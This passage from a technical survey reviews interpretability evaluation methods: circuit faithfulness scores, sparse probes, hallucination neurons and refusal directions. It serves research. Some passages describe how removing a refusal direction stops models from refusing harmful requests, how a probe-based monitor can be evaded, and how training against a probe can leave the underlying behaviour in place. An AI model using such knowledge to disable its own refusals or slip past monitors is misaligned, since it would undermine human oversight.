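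Subgroup scores only help if somebody has thought of the right subgroup, and worst cases can suggest one. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) computed the KL divergence between GPT-2 small and its IOI circuit on a million pairs of prompts, where the second prompt supplied the replacement activations. The average was 5.15, the 99th percentile 9.25 and the maximum 14.64. Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, which led them to suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Even the average is poor, probably in part because they let the second prompt differ in its object and place as well as its names. But a circuit for comparing years did much better on the same test, and its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

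A high percentile is easier to estimate than a maximum, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many samples it takes. The largest of 59 random values is above the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. A tight bound on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 samples. Neither bound limits how bad the results can be for inputs above that percentile.

A score should also come with the range of inputs it was measured on. The IOI prompts in that study used only eight possible objects, so the results don't cover other objects. Simplified models in particular can fail outside the data they were built on. Average steering effects should come with their input range too.

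Random sampling finds rare failures slowly, so it makes sense to search for them as well. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, do this for IIA by recording which pairs of inputs pass the swap test and looking for large groups in which nearly every pair passes. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each part is true half the time. The hypothesis that one location in the model stored the final answer had an IIA of about 78%. When they sorted the inputs by whether "A and B" was true, the hypothesis held for pairs within each group but not for pairs with one input from each.

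The explanation is that this location stores only C. Some arithmetic shows how that can score so well. If the copied C is true, the output is true whether the location stores C or the full answer, so the test passes. If C is false, the test passes only when "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which happens 10 times in 16. The expected IIA is therefore

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{10}{16}\approx 81\%$$

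which is close to what Li and colleagues measured for the wrong hypothesis.

They found a similar pattern in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which had to look up who did what in a list of ten short statements. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs passed overall, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, and badly for the six in between. "It uses position for items near the ends of the list" is a better summary than the original hypothesis, and more useful than a low average. However, the method first discards every input the model gets wrong, so it would have missed the gap that Zhang and colleagues found.

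### How the reference changes the score

Loss recovered depends heavily on its floor. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, an SAE raises it to 2.2, and replacing the activation with zeros raises it to 12. With 12 as the floor, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss. If the floor instead comes from replacing the activation with its average, which raises the loss only to 4, the same SAE recovers 90%, even though it still adds 0.2 to the model's loss.

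Gao and colleagues criticize the zero floor for this reason. Their SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss by that measure. Yet with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its compute. The compute comparison is much easier to interpret than the percentage of loss recovered.

The score also depends on which tokens are counted, because tokens that are easy to predict can dilute errors on hard ones. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a good example of how to report a score. It specifies a zero floor, counts every token except padding, and uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens held out from SAE training.

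Circuit scores depend on even more choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-evaluated the hand-found IOI circuit, which had recovered 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially, in one version to a median well over 100%. Taking replacement activations from another prompt instead of an average, or ablating at every token position, lowered it. The circuit also scored higher on prompts where the repeated name came first.

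The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit does so by 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on some prompts, and took the wide spread as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

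Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, disagree about the extreme values. They show that these mostly occur where the model's own preference is close to zero, so the formula divides by a tiny number even though the gap between circuit and model is small. This seems right, and it is a reason to report the gap alongside the percentage. The average is still a poor summary, however, because they also found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for differently worded prompts on the same task. For subject–verb agreement, the wordings fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections.

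Some of these choices change what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, built from a known program, that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it carries only the position of each character. Zeroing that connection breaks the program, so under zero ablation it belongs in the circuit. If its activation is instead replaced with one from another text, the positions stay the same and the connection appears unnecessary. They also recommend zero ablation for someone who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for someone who takes that behavior as given.

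Later results confirm that the choice of replacement activation can reverse a comparison. Zhang and colleagues scored four IOI circuits with three kinds of replacement activation, where a perfect score is 1.

| How the circuit was found | Average activation | Activation from another prompt | Learned constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC (automated) | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
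| EAP-IG (automated) | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning (automated) | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

With average activations, the hand-found circuit looks nearly perfect and Edge Pruning's is the worst of the four, but the two swap rankings when the activations come from another prompt.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this leads researchers to pick the wrong circuit. They made pairs of equally large circuits by exchanging parts of known ones, then checked whether the circuit with the better KL score also did better on new prompts. On a task that requires completing a date range with a later year, the worse circuit had the better score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. In the second case, the circuit with the better score was on average 26 percentage points worse.

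That comparison somewhat favors replacements from other prompts, because Geng and colleagues also used them to decide which circuit was better. But even when both measurements used the same replacements, the problem remained. Among circuits from four automated search methods, the worse circuit had the better KL score in 13% to 24% of pairs. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the ablation itself, which gives the remaining components inputs they would not receive in the intact model. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 cases where the wrong ranking had persisted, the better circuit got the better score in 96.

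## Sparse probes: what can be read is not always what is used

The usual fidelity score for a sparse probe is its accuracy on examples held out of training. High accuracy from a handful of neurons supports the claim that their activations show whether a property is present. Saying that the model stores the property in those neurons adds two claims, which need different experiments. The first is that changing the neurons changes the model's behavior in the way their label implies. The second is that no other neurons do the same job.

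### Fitting a sparse probe

A linear probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds the results, and predicts that a property is present if the total exceeds a threshold. The simplest way to make the probe sparse is to allow at most $k$ nonzero weights. Choosing the neurons is hard because a layer of 10,240 neurons contains about 179 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the property. For small $k$, they then use an algorithm that provably finds the best set among these. For larger $k$, they fit a probe, drop the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeat.

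The other common method is an L1 penalty. The researcher chooses the weights $\theta_j$ that minimize

$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Most weights end up at exactly zero, and the researcher reports the neurons whose weights do not. The inputs can also be SAE latents instead of neurons, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

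If several neurons carry the same information, an L1 penalty makes the choice among them almost arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations and the prediction needs a total weight of 2. The penalty is $2\lambda$ whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half, so a tiny difference in the training data can decide which neuron gets all of it. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, would be $4\lambda$ for one neuron and $2\lambda$ for an even split, so both neurons would stay in the probe. A zero weight in a sparse probe therefore doesn't show that a neuron lacks the information.

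The label also depends on the negative examples, as with the politicians' names earlier. Gurnee and colleagues suggest looking at the probe's errors for clues. If a probe for French finds nearly all French text but also flags a lot of other text, its neurons may respond to something broader, or to several unrelated things. If it is nearly always right when it flags a passage but misses many French passages, it may have found something narrower, such as French nouns.

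### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe is a trained model, so it can learn to do a task that the larger model never did. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They then created a control task by assigning every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have represented these tags, because Hewitt and Liang had just made them up. A probe could only do well by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. They defined

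$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could have got most of its accuracy by memorizing words.

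Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with tagging. They also probed an untrained network that received the same word inputs, and it scored 96.3%, so judging by accuracy alone, ELMo's training would seem to have added almost nothing.

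*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because their random tags look nothing like language. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible control probe only memorizes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes by description length instead, arguing that this avoids the tuning that selectivity requires. Researchers still use controls, though, and now design them around the particular shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The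 control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

A probe limited to a few neurons has little capacity to memorize words, which Gurnee and colleagues count as an advantage of sparsity. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Even if the activations do encode it, the model may not use it.

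### Why the most accurate probe can have no effect

*Pretty Linear Liars* uses simple algebra to show how this happens for regression probes, which predict a number, such as a person's year of birth, from all the entries of an activation. The derivation describes each activation by its coordinates along the principal directions, which are found by principal component analysis. These coordinates are uncorrelated, so each of the probe's weights can be worked out separately.

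Take one principal direction. Let $z_j$ be the coordinate of example $j$ along it and $f_j$ the target, both with their averages subtracted. The best weight $w$ minimizes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(wz_j-f_j)^2+\lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\left(\sum z_j^2+\lambda\right)=\sum z_jf_j$. Dividing both sides by $n$ turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(z,f)}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}$$

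This is ordinary least squares when $\lambda=0$ and ridge regression when $\lambda>0$. Without the penalty, the denominator is tiny for a direction along which activations barely vary, so even a small accidental covariance produces a large weight.

Suppose a dataset has 2,500 examples, a target with variance 1, and two principal directions, one with high variance and one with low variance. The ridge penalty is 250, so $\lambda/n=0.1$.

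| | Loud direction | Quiet direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Weight without a penalty | 0.25 | 2 |
| Weight with ridge | 0.244 | 0.002 |

The quiet direction's correlation with the target is only 0.02, which is typical of chance in a sample this large. Yet without a penalty, its weight is eight times that of the loud direction. The probes with and without the penalty predict the target almost equally well, leaving 75.01% and 74.96% of its variance unexplained, respectively.

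The ridge probe and the unpenalized probe behave very differently under intervention. Suppose the model uses only the loud direction. A researcher takes a source activation that is 4 units higher than the base along the loud direction and 0.02 higher along the quiet one, and copies its component along the probe's direction into the base. The base moves almost exactly 4 units along the loud direction with the ridge probe, but only 0.06 with the unpenalized probe, so the output would hardly change with the unpenalized probe.

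*Pretty Linear Liars* reports this pattern in two real networks. One is a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The ideal prediction depends on how probable each state is given the sequence so far, and both can be calculated exactly. The other is Llama-2-7B, which completed "was born in 19" for 8,000 named people. The researchers copied one coordinate from the model's run on a source person to its run on a base person, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the source's. For comparison, they also trained a direction on the results of such interventions. The table gives mean squared errors.

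| Network | Direction | Decoding error | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unpenalized probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| | Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| | Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 |

On Llama-2-7B, the probe that decodes best has an intervention error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe roughly halves the error to 6.4, but control is still only partial, since predictions are typically off by about two and a half decades.

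Testing on held-out examples reveals the problem in Llama-2-7B but not in the small transformer. In Llama-2-7B, the unpenalized probe's decoding error rose from 0.05 on training examples to 0.38 on held-out ones. In the small transformer, the unpenalized probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences, but it still had no effect.

As the ridge penalty $\lambda$ grows, a regression probe's weights become proportional to covariance with the target, so a high-variance direction unrelated to the target gets no weight. In Llama-2-7B, the ridge direction gave little weight to the top principal direction, whose variance was about 6,700 times as large. But the penalty doesn't guarantee that the probe finds a direction the model uses, and the researchers chose the penalty's strength by running interventions. The derivation covers only regression probes, whereas most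 probes are classifiers, and the experiments include only one large language model.

Similar gaps have appeared with other methods. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares how heavily a probe relies on each SAE latent with how much a small change to that latent shifts the model's choice between "True" and "False". Many of the latents the probe relied on seemed to carry readable information without driving the choice. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports informative probes in Chameleon-7B and in part of another model, BAGEL. Intervening on a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but in that part of BAGEL, neither a one-direction nor a sixteen-direction intervention had an effect specific to spatial information.

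There is still good reason to expect linear probes to find things that matter. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out that parts of a transformer read activations by multiplying them by fixed matrices. A feature read this way must occupy the same directions in every context, so a linear probe can find it too. To test the argument, they trained a small transformer on modular division, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock (here at 97), and replaced its usual linear output step with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy and a linear probe only about 20%, although in some runs the model developed a linear structure anyway and the probe succeeded. The argument explains why a probe can find what the model reads linearly, but the probe may also find information that the model never reads.

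### Hallucination neurons

A recent dispute about why models make things up shows that neurons that predict a behavior do not necessarily cause it, and are not necessarily the only neurons involved. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured each neuron's contribution to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. A probe with an L1 penalty then selected fewer than 0.1% of the neurons as predictors of wrong answers.

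Detection worked fairly well. On new trivia questions, the probes were 70% to 84% accurate across six models. Probes on the same number of random neurons were 56% to 68% accurate, and guessing would give 50%. The probes also beat random neurons on biomedical questions. On questions about things that do not exist, they beat random neurons in five of the six models, but accuracy was only 43% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random neurons did better than chance on trivia, which suggests that the information is spread widely through the network.

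To test whether the selected neurons had a causal role, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, trust misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons control "over-compliance", of which hallucination is one form. But they do not describe scaling random neurons for comparison. They also chose the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model answered trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed, so the selection was not independent of the intervention.

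Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, then proposed five diagnostics for claims of this kind:

1. Does each selected neuron have a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with a neuron that the probe left out?
2. Does the probe select the same neurons after resampling the training data?
3. Do the selected neurons also rank highest under an L2 penalty?
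4. Does intervening on them do more than intervening on random neurons from the same layers?
5. Do the same neurons turn up in other datasets and models?

Cavus and colleagues applied these to Gemma 3 4B, one of the original six models, and to a related medical model, MedGemma 4B. Detection replicated, with AUROCs in Gemma of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on general web questions. They describe some of their gaps as larger than the original ones, but the two aren't comparable because they subtracted 0.5 from an AUROC, while the original gaps are differences in accuracy from random neurons.

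The next table gives Gemma's results for the first three diagnostics. Overlap is the number of neurons that two selected sets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Questions | Neurons with a close correlate | Average overlap after resampling | Share kept under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| General web | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

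In all, 19 of 22 neurons had a close correlate outside the selected set. An overlap of 0.47 means two sets of ten share about six neurons. The L2 penalty kept one of ten neurons, two of eight and none of four. These results are roughly what we would expect if the L1 penalty were selecting among neurons with similar information, as in the two-neuron example. A correlation of 0.7 means two neurons share only about half their variance, so they are not necessarily duplicates. Still, the results are strong evidence against unique location, as Cavus and colleagues also conclude.

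Their evidence for a causal role is much weaker than they suggest. They measured how often the models answered correctly under each intervention:

| Model and questions | Selected neurons set to zero | No intervention | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

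Cavus and colleagues conclude that zeroing the selected neurons has a significant effect that random neurons do not reproduce. On trivia, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.4. On biomedical questions, the selected neurons lowered it by 0.9, while random neurons raised it by 1.8, a larger change. The significance test compared zeroing with no intervention, not with random neurons. Accuracy also fell both when the researchers zeroed the selected neurons and when they doubled the activations, although suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should make answers more accurate. General damage to the model could explain this, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule it out.

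In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) set the selected neurons to zero in three models and found no statistically significant effect on the hallucination rate, which changed by 0.19 percentage points. They conclude that the neurons are reliable markers of hallucination but cannot be used to change it, at least when so few are involved. Gao and colleagues measured compliance rather than factual accuracy, so both results could be correct.

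The results of the two follow-up papers seem to conflict on whether detection carries over to new subjects. Cavus and colleagues found that a probe trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions, even though the neurons selected for the two datasets only partly overlapped. Vaddi and Vaddi found that the average AUROC fell from 0.78 within a domain to 0.56 across domains. The results probably differ because Cavus and colleagues used three sets of factual questions, while Vaddi and Vaddi's six domains included moral judgments, the sentiment of financial news and security flaws in code. A wrong answer about whether code is secure may have little in common with an invented fact.

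The best evidence for a causal role comes from a study of invented citations. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that predict errors in each part of a reference, such as the title or the authors. They combined L1 and L2 penalties, repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data, and kept only neurons selected more than 60% of the time. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met this threshold. Suppressing the title neurons raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, and suppressing the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. Suppressing random neurons lowered both accuracies.

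This is a better design, and the effect is in the expected direction. But each condition had only about 100 references, so the gains are six or seven references each. Suppressing the neurons for years and venues lowered accuracy on those fields, and across all five fields the advantage over random neurons just missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). Suppressing the title neurons also raised accuracy on years by 6 points, so their effect was not specific to titles. Quadrupling the title neurons' activations cut title accuracy to 4.7%, but there was no matching test with random neurons, and accuracy on every other field also fell sharply.

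### An accurate probe for the wrong concept

A probe may detect something that usually accompanies the property in its label, rather than the property itself. In the H-Neurons training data, the answers that were always right came from different questions than the answers that were always wrong. A probe could therefore do well by detecting obscure topics, on which models make more mistakes, without detecting anything about how the model invents an answer.

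Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how accurate a probe can be when it relies on such correlates. They used the image classifier ResNet50 and 148 concepts, such as "horse". For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 images that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe to detect images like these, so its training data contained no horses labeled as horses. When tested on real horses and the other concepts, the second kind of probe was 74% accurate on average, against 81% for the ordinary kind and 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions were quite similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean identical). The similarity between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, was 0.44.

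Some of the wrongly flagged images may have contained things that resemble the concept, such as other four-legged animals, so background scenery may not account for all of the 74%. The ordinary probes also had only 100 training images each and no penalty, which probably made them rely more on correlates. Even so, 81% accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has found the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that researchers carefully examine directions found without labels but rarely question those trained on a named concept.

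### When detection is enough

These problems often don't matter for a monitor, which only has to raise an alarm at the right time. It doesn't need to find a unique location, since any of several correlated neurons will do. A probe can even be more useful than asking the model. In experiments described in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed a model's activations at one place in a list of sentences, and a linear probe could recover the location even when the model's own answer was wrong.

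A monitor needs to be tested on the kind of inputs it will receive. A hallucination detector trained on trivia may be adequate for other factual questions but not for reviewing code, and Vaddi and Vaddi recommend recalibrating for each domain. The monitor also needs an acceptable rate of false alarms, which AUROC doesn't specify. Suppose a probe catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a second check, but not if it automatically blocks the user.

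Detecting a correlate is no longer enough when someone has a reason to separate it from the behavior. In the toy refusal model, a user can easily evade the punctuation probe by ending a dangerous request with a full stop. Similarly, if developers penalize a model whenever the probe detects the correlate, training can remove the correlate and leave the behavior, because the behavior never depended on it. Developers who want to change the behavior by editing the neurons also need evidence that those neurons help cause it. If they plan to eliminate the behavior by deleting the neurons, they also need to show that no other neurons can produce it.

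## Single-feature stories: sufficient, necessary and unique causes

People use "Feature F controls behavior B" to make up to four claims, each of which needs a different experiment. F is sufficient if turning it on produces B, and necessary if B does not occur without it. F is unique if nothing else in the model has the same effect. F is correctly named if it represents what its label describes.

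| Claim | Experiment | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Copy or add F into runs without B | The model may not ordinarily produce B this way |
| Necessary | Remove F from runs with B | The removal may damage other things that B needs |
| Unique | Look for other components that pass the first two tests | The search may miss some |
| Correctly named | Compare inputs where the label and its usual companions disagree | Nobody may have thought of the right companion |

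Sufficiency and necessity are independent claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates this with logic gates. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two internal alarms is on, one for violence and one for fraud. Turning on the violence alarm during a harmless request causes a refusal, so that alarm is sufficient. If a request triggers both alarms, the model still refuses when the violence alarm is turned off, so that alarm isn't necessary. If the model refused only when both alarms were on, each alarm would be necessary but not sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish two directions of patching. Copying an activation from a run with the behavior into a run without it tests sufficiency, and copying in the opposite direction tests necessity.

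A component can pass the tests for both sufficiency and necessity without being unique. If a harm detector is the only thing that turns on a refusal signal, the detector and the signal are each sufficient and necessary. A researcher who has found one of them can't tell from these tests which one it is. Joshi and colleagues add that a patching result is usually an average over many inputs, while necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input.

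### One refusal direction or several?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identifies a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. These results are evidence that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal on the prompts tested, but not that it is unique.

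*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds concern safety, content policy or professional advice. The others include refusals of requests that the model lacks the ability to fulfill, that treat it as human, or that are too vague to answer, as well as mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

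In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, because when Joad and colleagues recomputed a refusal direction from small random samples of the same data, the results had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the direction computed from all the data.

Yet the directions did much the same thing when Joad and colleagues steered with them. They used 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. The same strength has a larger effect along some directions than others, so the fairest comparison is between settings that cause a similar number of wrong refusals. These are six such settings for Gemma:

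| Kind of refusal behind the direction | Strength | Refused when it should | Refused when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as human | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Requests with no definite answer | 60 | 98% | 71% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 60 | 95% | 69% |
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 30 | 95% | 65% |

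The trade-off is nearly identical, although refusal rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences. The baselines are also a bit puzzling, because the unsteered model should refuse half of each group by design, but Llama's refusal rates start at 44% and 26%.

In the toy refusal model, quite different directions can have the same effect. The model's score is 0.6 times the first entry plus 0.8 times the second, and it refuses when the score exceeds 1. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. The request to translate a letter scores 0, but adding 3 units of either direction raises the score to 1.8 or 2.4, and the model refuses. Any direction with a positive cosine similarity to (0.6, 0.8, 0) will also cause refusal if enough of it is added.

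Removal is more selective. Suppose the first entry represents violence and the second theft. Without its first entry, the bomb request scores 0.8 and the model complies, while the request for stolen cards still scores 2. Similarly, Joad and colleagues found that removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time on the four kinds involving ability or missing information. On prompts pooled from all 11 kinds, however, removing the same direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model. That is hard to reconcile with the first result, since most of the pooled prompts were about safety or content. Either way, the safety direction does not account for refusal in general.

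The directions also affect how a model refuses. Steering with the "treats the model as human" direction produced replies about not being a person, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues explain the shared effect by overlap in SAE latents. Of the 1,000 latents most associated with each kind of refusal, about 880 were common to all 11 kinds. Some of that overlap probably comes from the method, because ten of the kinds used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

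Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found cones of directions that all mediate refusal, as well as several directions that work independently of one another. The single-direction story is therefore wrong about how models represent refusal, though nearly right about how to control it. It is adequate for predicting that pushing a model's activations along that direction will cause more refusals, but not for working out why a model refused a particular request.

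### Harm or refusal?

The name "refusal direction" may not describe what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues use it only to describe what the direction does, and acknowledge that it might represent something like harm or danger. The usual comparison can't distinguish harm from refusal because it compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers.

Joad and colleagues also separated the two by comparing refused and answered requests within each category. When all the requests were harmless, the resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.10 to the usual one, and when all were harmful, about 0.47. If the usual direction represented refusal alone, both numbers should be close to 1. The harmless comparison is less reliable because the model wrongly refused few harmless requests, but a gap this large suggests that the usual direction mostly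 reflects refusal of harmful requests in particular.

According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different positions in the prompt. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak made it comply. Refusal is therefore the wrong thing to measure for an overseer who wants to know whether a model recognizes danger.

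### A direction the model does not ordinarily use

A sufficiency test can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens when researchers patch a single direction. It takes two ingredients. The first is an inert direction $n$, along which activations differ between prompts but which the rest of the model ignores. The second is a dormant direction $d$, which would change the output if activations moved along it, but on these prompts they don't. Patching either one alone has no effect. Now combine them, with $n$ and $d$ at right angles and each of length 1:

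$$v=\frac{n+d}{\sqrt2}$$

Patching along $v$ from a source activation $h_s$ into a base activation $h_b$ gives

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h_b+\big(v\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,v$$

The two activations do not differ along $d$, so $v\cdot(h_s-h_b)=n\cdot(h_s-h_b)/\sqrt2$. If the model's next step multiplies by a matrix $W$, then $Wn=0$ because $n$ is inert, which leaves $Wv=Wd/\sqrt2$. The patch therefore changes the result by

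$$Wh_{\text{patched}}-Wh_b=\tfrac12\,\big(n\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,Wd$$

The inert part determines the size of the change, and the dormant part carries it to the output.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes a number $x$, computes the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals $x$. The first entry is inert, the second is dormant, and the third seems to carry the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation (1, 0, 1). This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5, the same output as copying the third entry from the source.

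They then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, where the model must work out which of two names is repeated. They trained one direction in the neurons of an MLP layer and another in the model's main activation after that layer, each so that patching it would make the model act as if the names had appeared in the other order. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name and how often it changed the answer. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

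| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Main-activation direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Main-activation direction without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole main activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, so the layer apparently doesn't supply the information about name order, even though one direction within it seemed to. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLP layers, where many directions have no effect on the layer's output. This layer has 3,072 neurons and an output of 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions don't affect the output.

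Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion", mainly because acceptable explanations fail the same test of whether a direction keeps its effect without its inert part. In the toy network, the third entry is the direction (0, 0, 1), which splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, −0.4, 0.8). The second part is inert because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. When they patched using only the first part, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the supposedly genuine direction kept only 20% of its effect.

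That calculation depends on whether the shortened direction is rescaled to length 1. Patching the subspace it spans would require rescaling, but Wu and colleagues did not do it. With rescaling, the third entry and the "illusory" direction both keep their full effect. Without it, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third entry. The test fails to pick out the third entry either way, so the objection holds for the toy network.

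Nothing in that network makes the third entry special. The directions $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ and the third entry contribute $x$, $-x$ and $x$ to the output, respectively. Patching the first direction replaces the first $x$, and patching the third entry replaces the last. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here. They argue that real networks are different, because a similar change of coordinates would have to mix activations from separate components.

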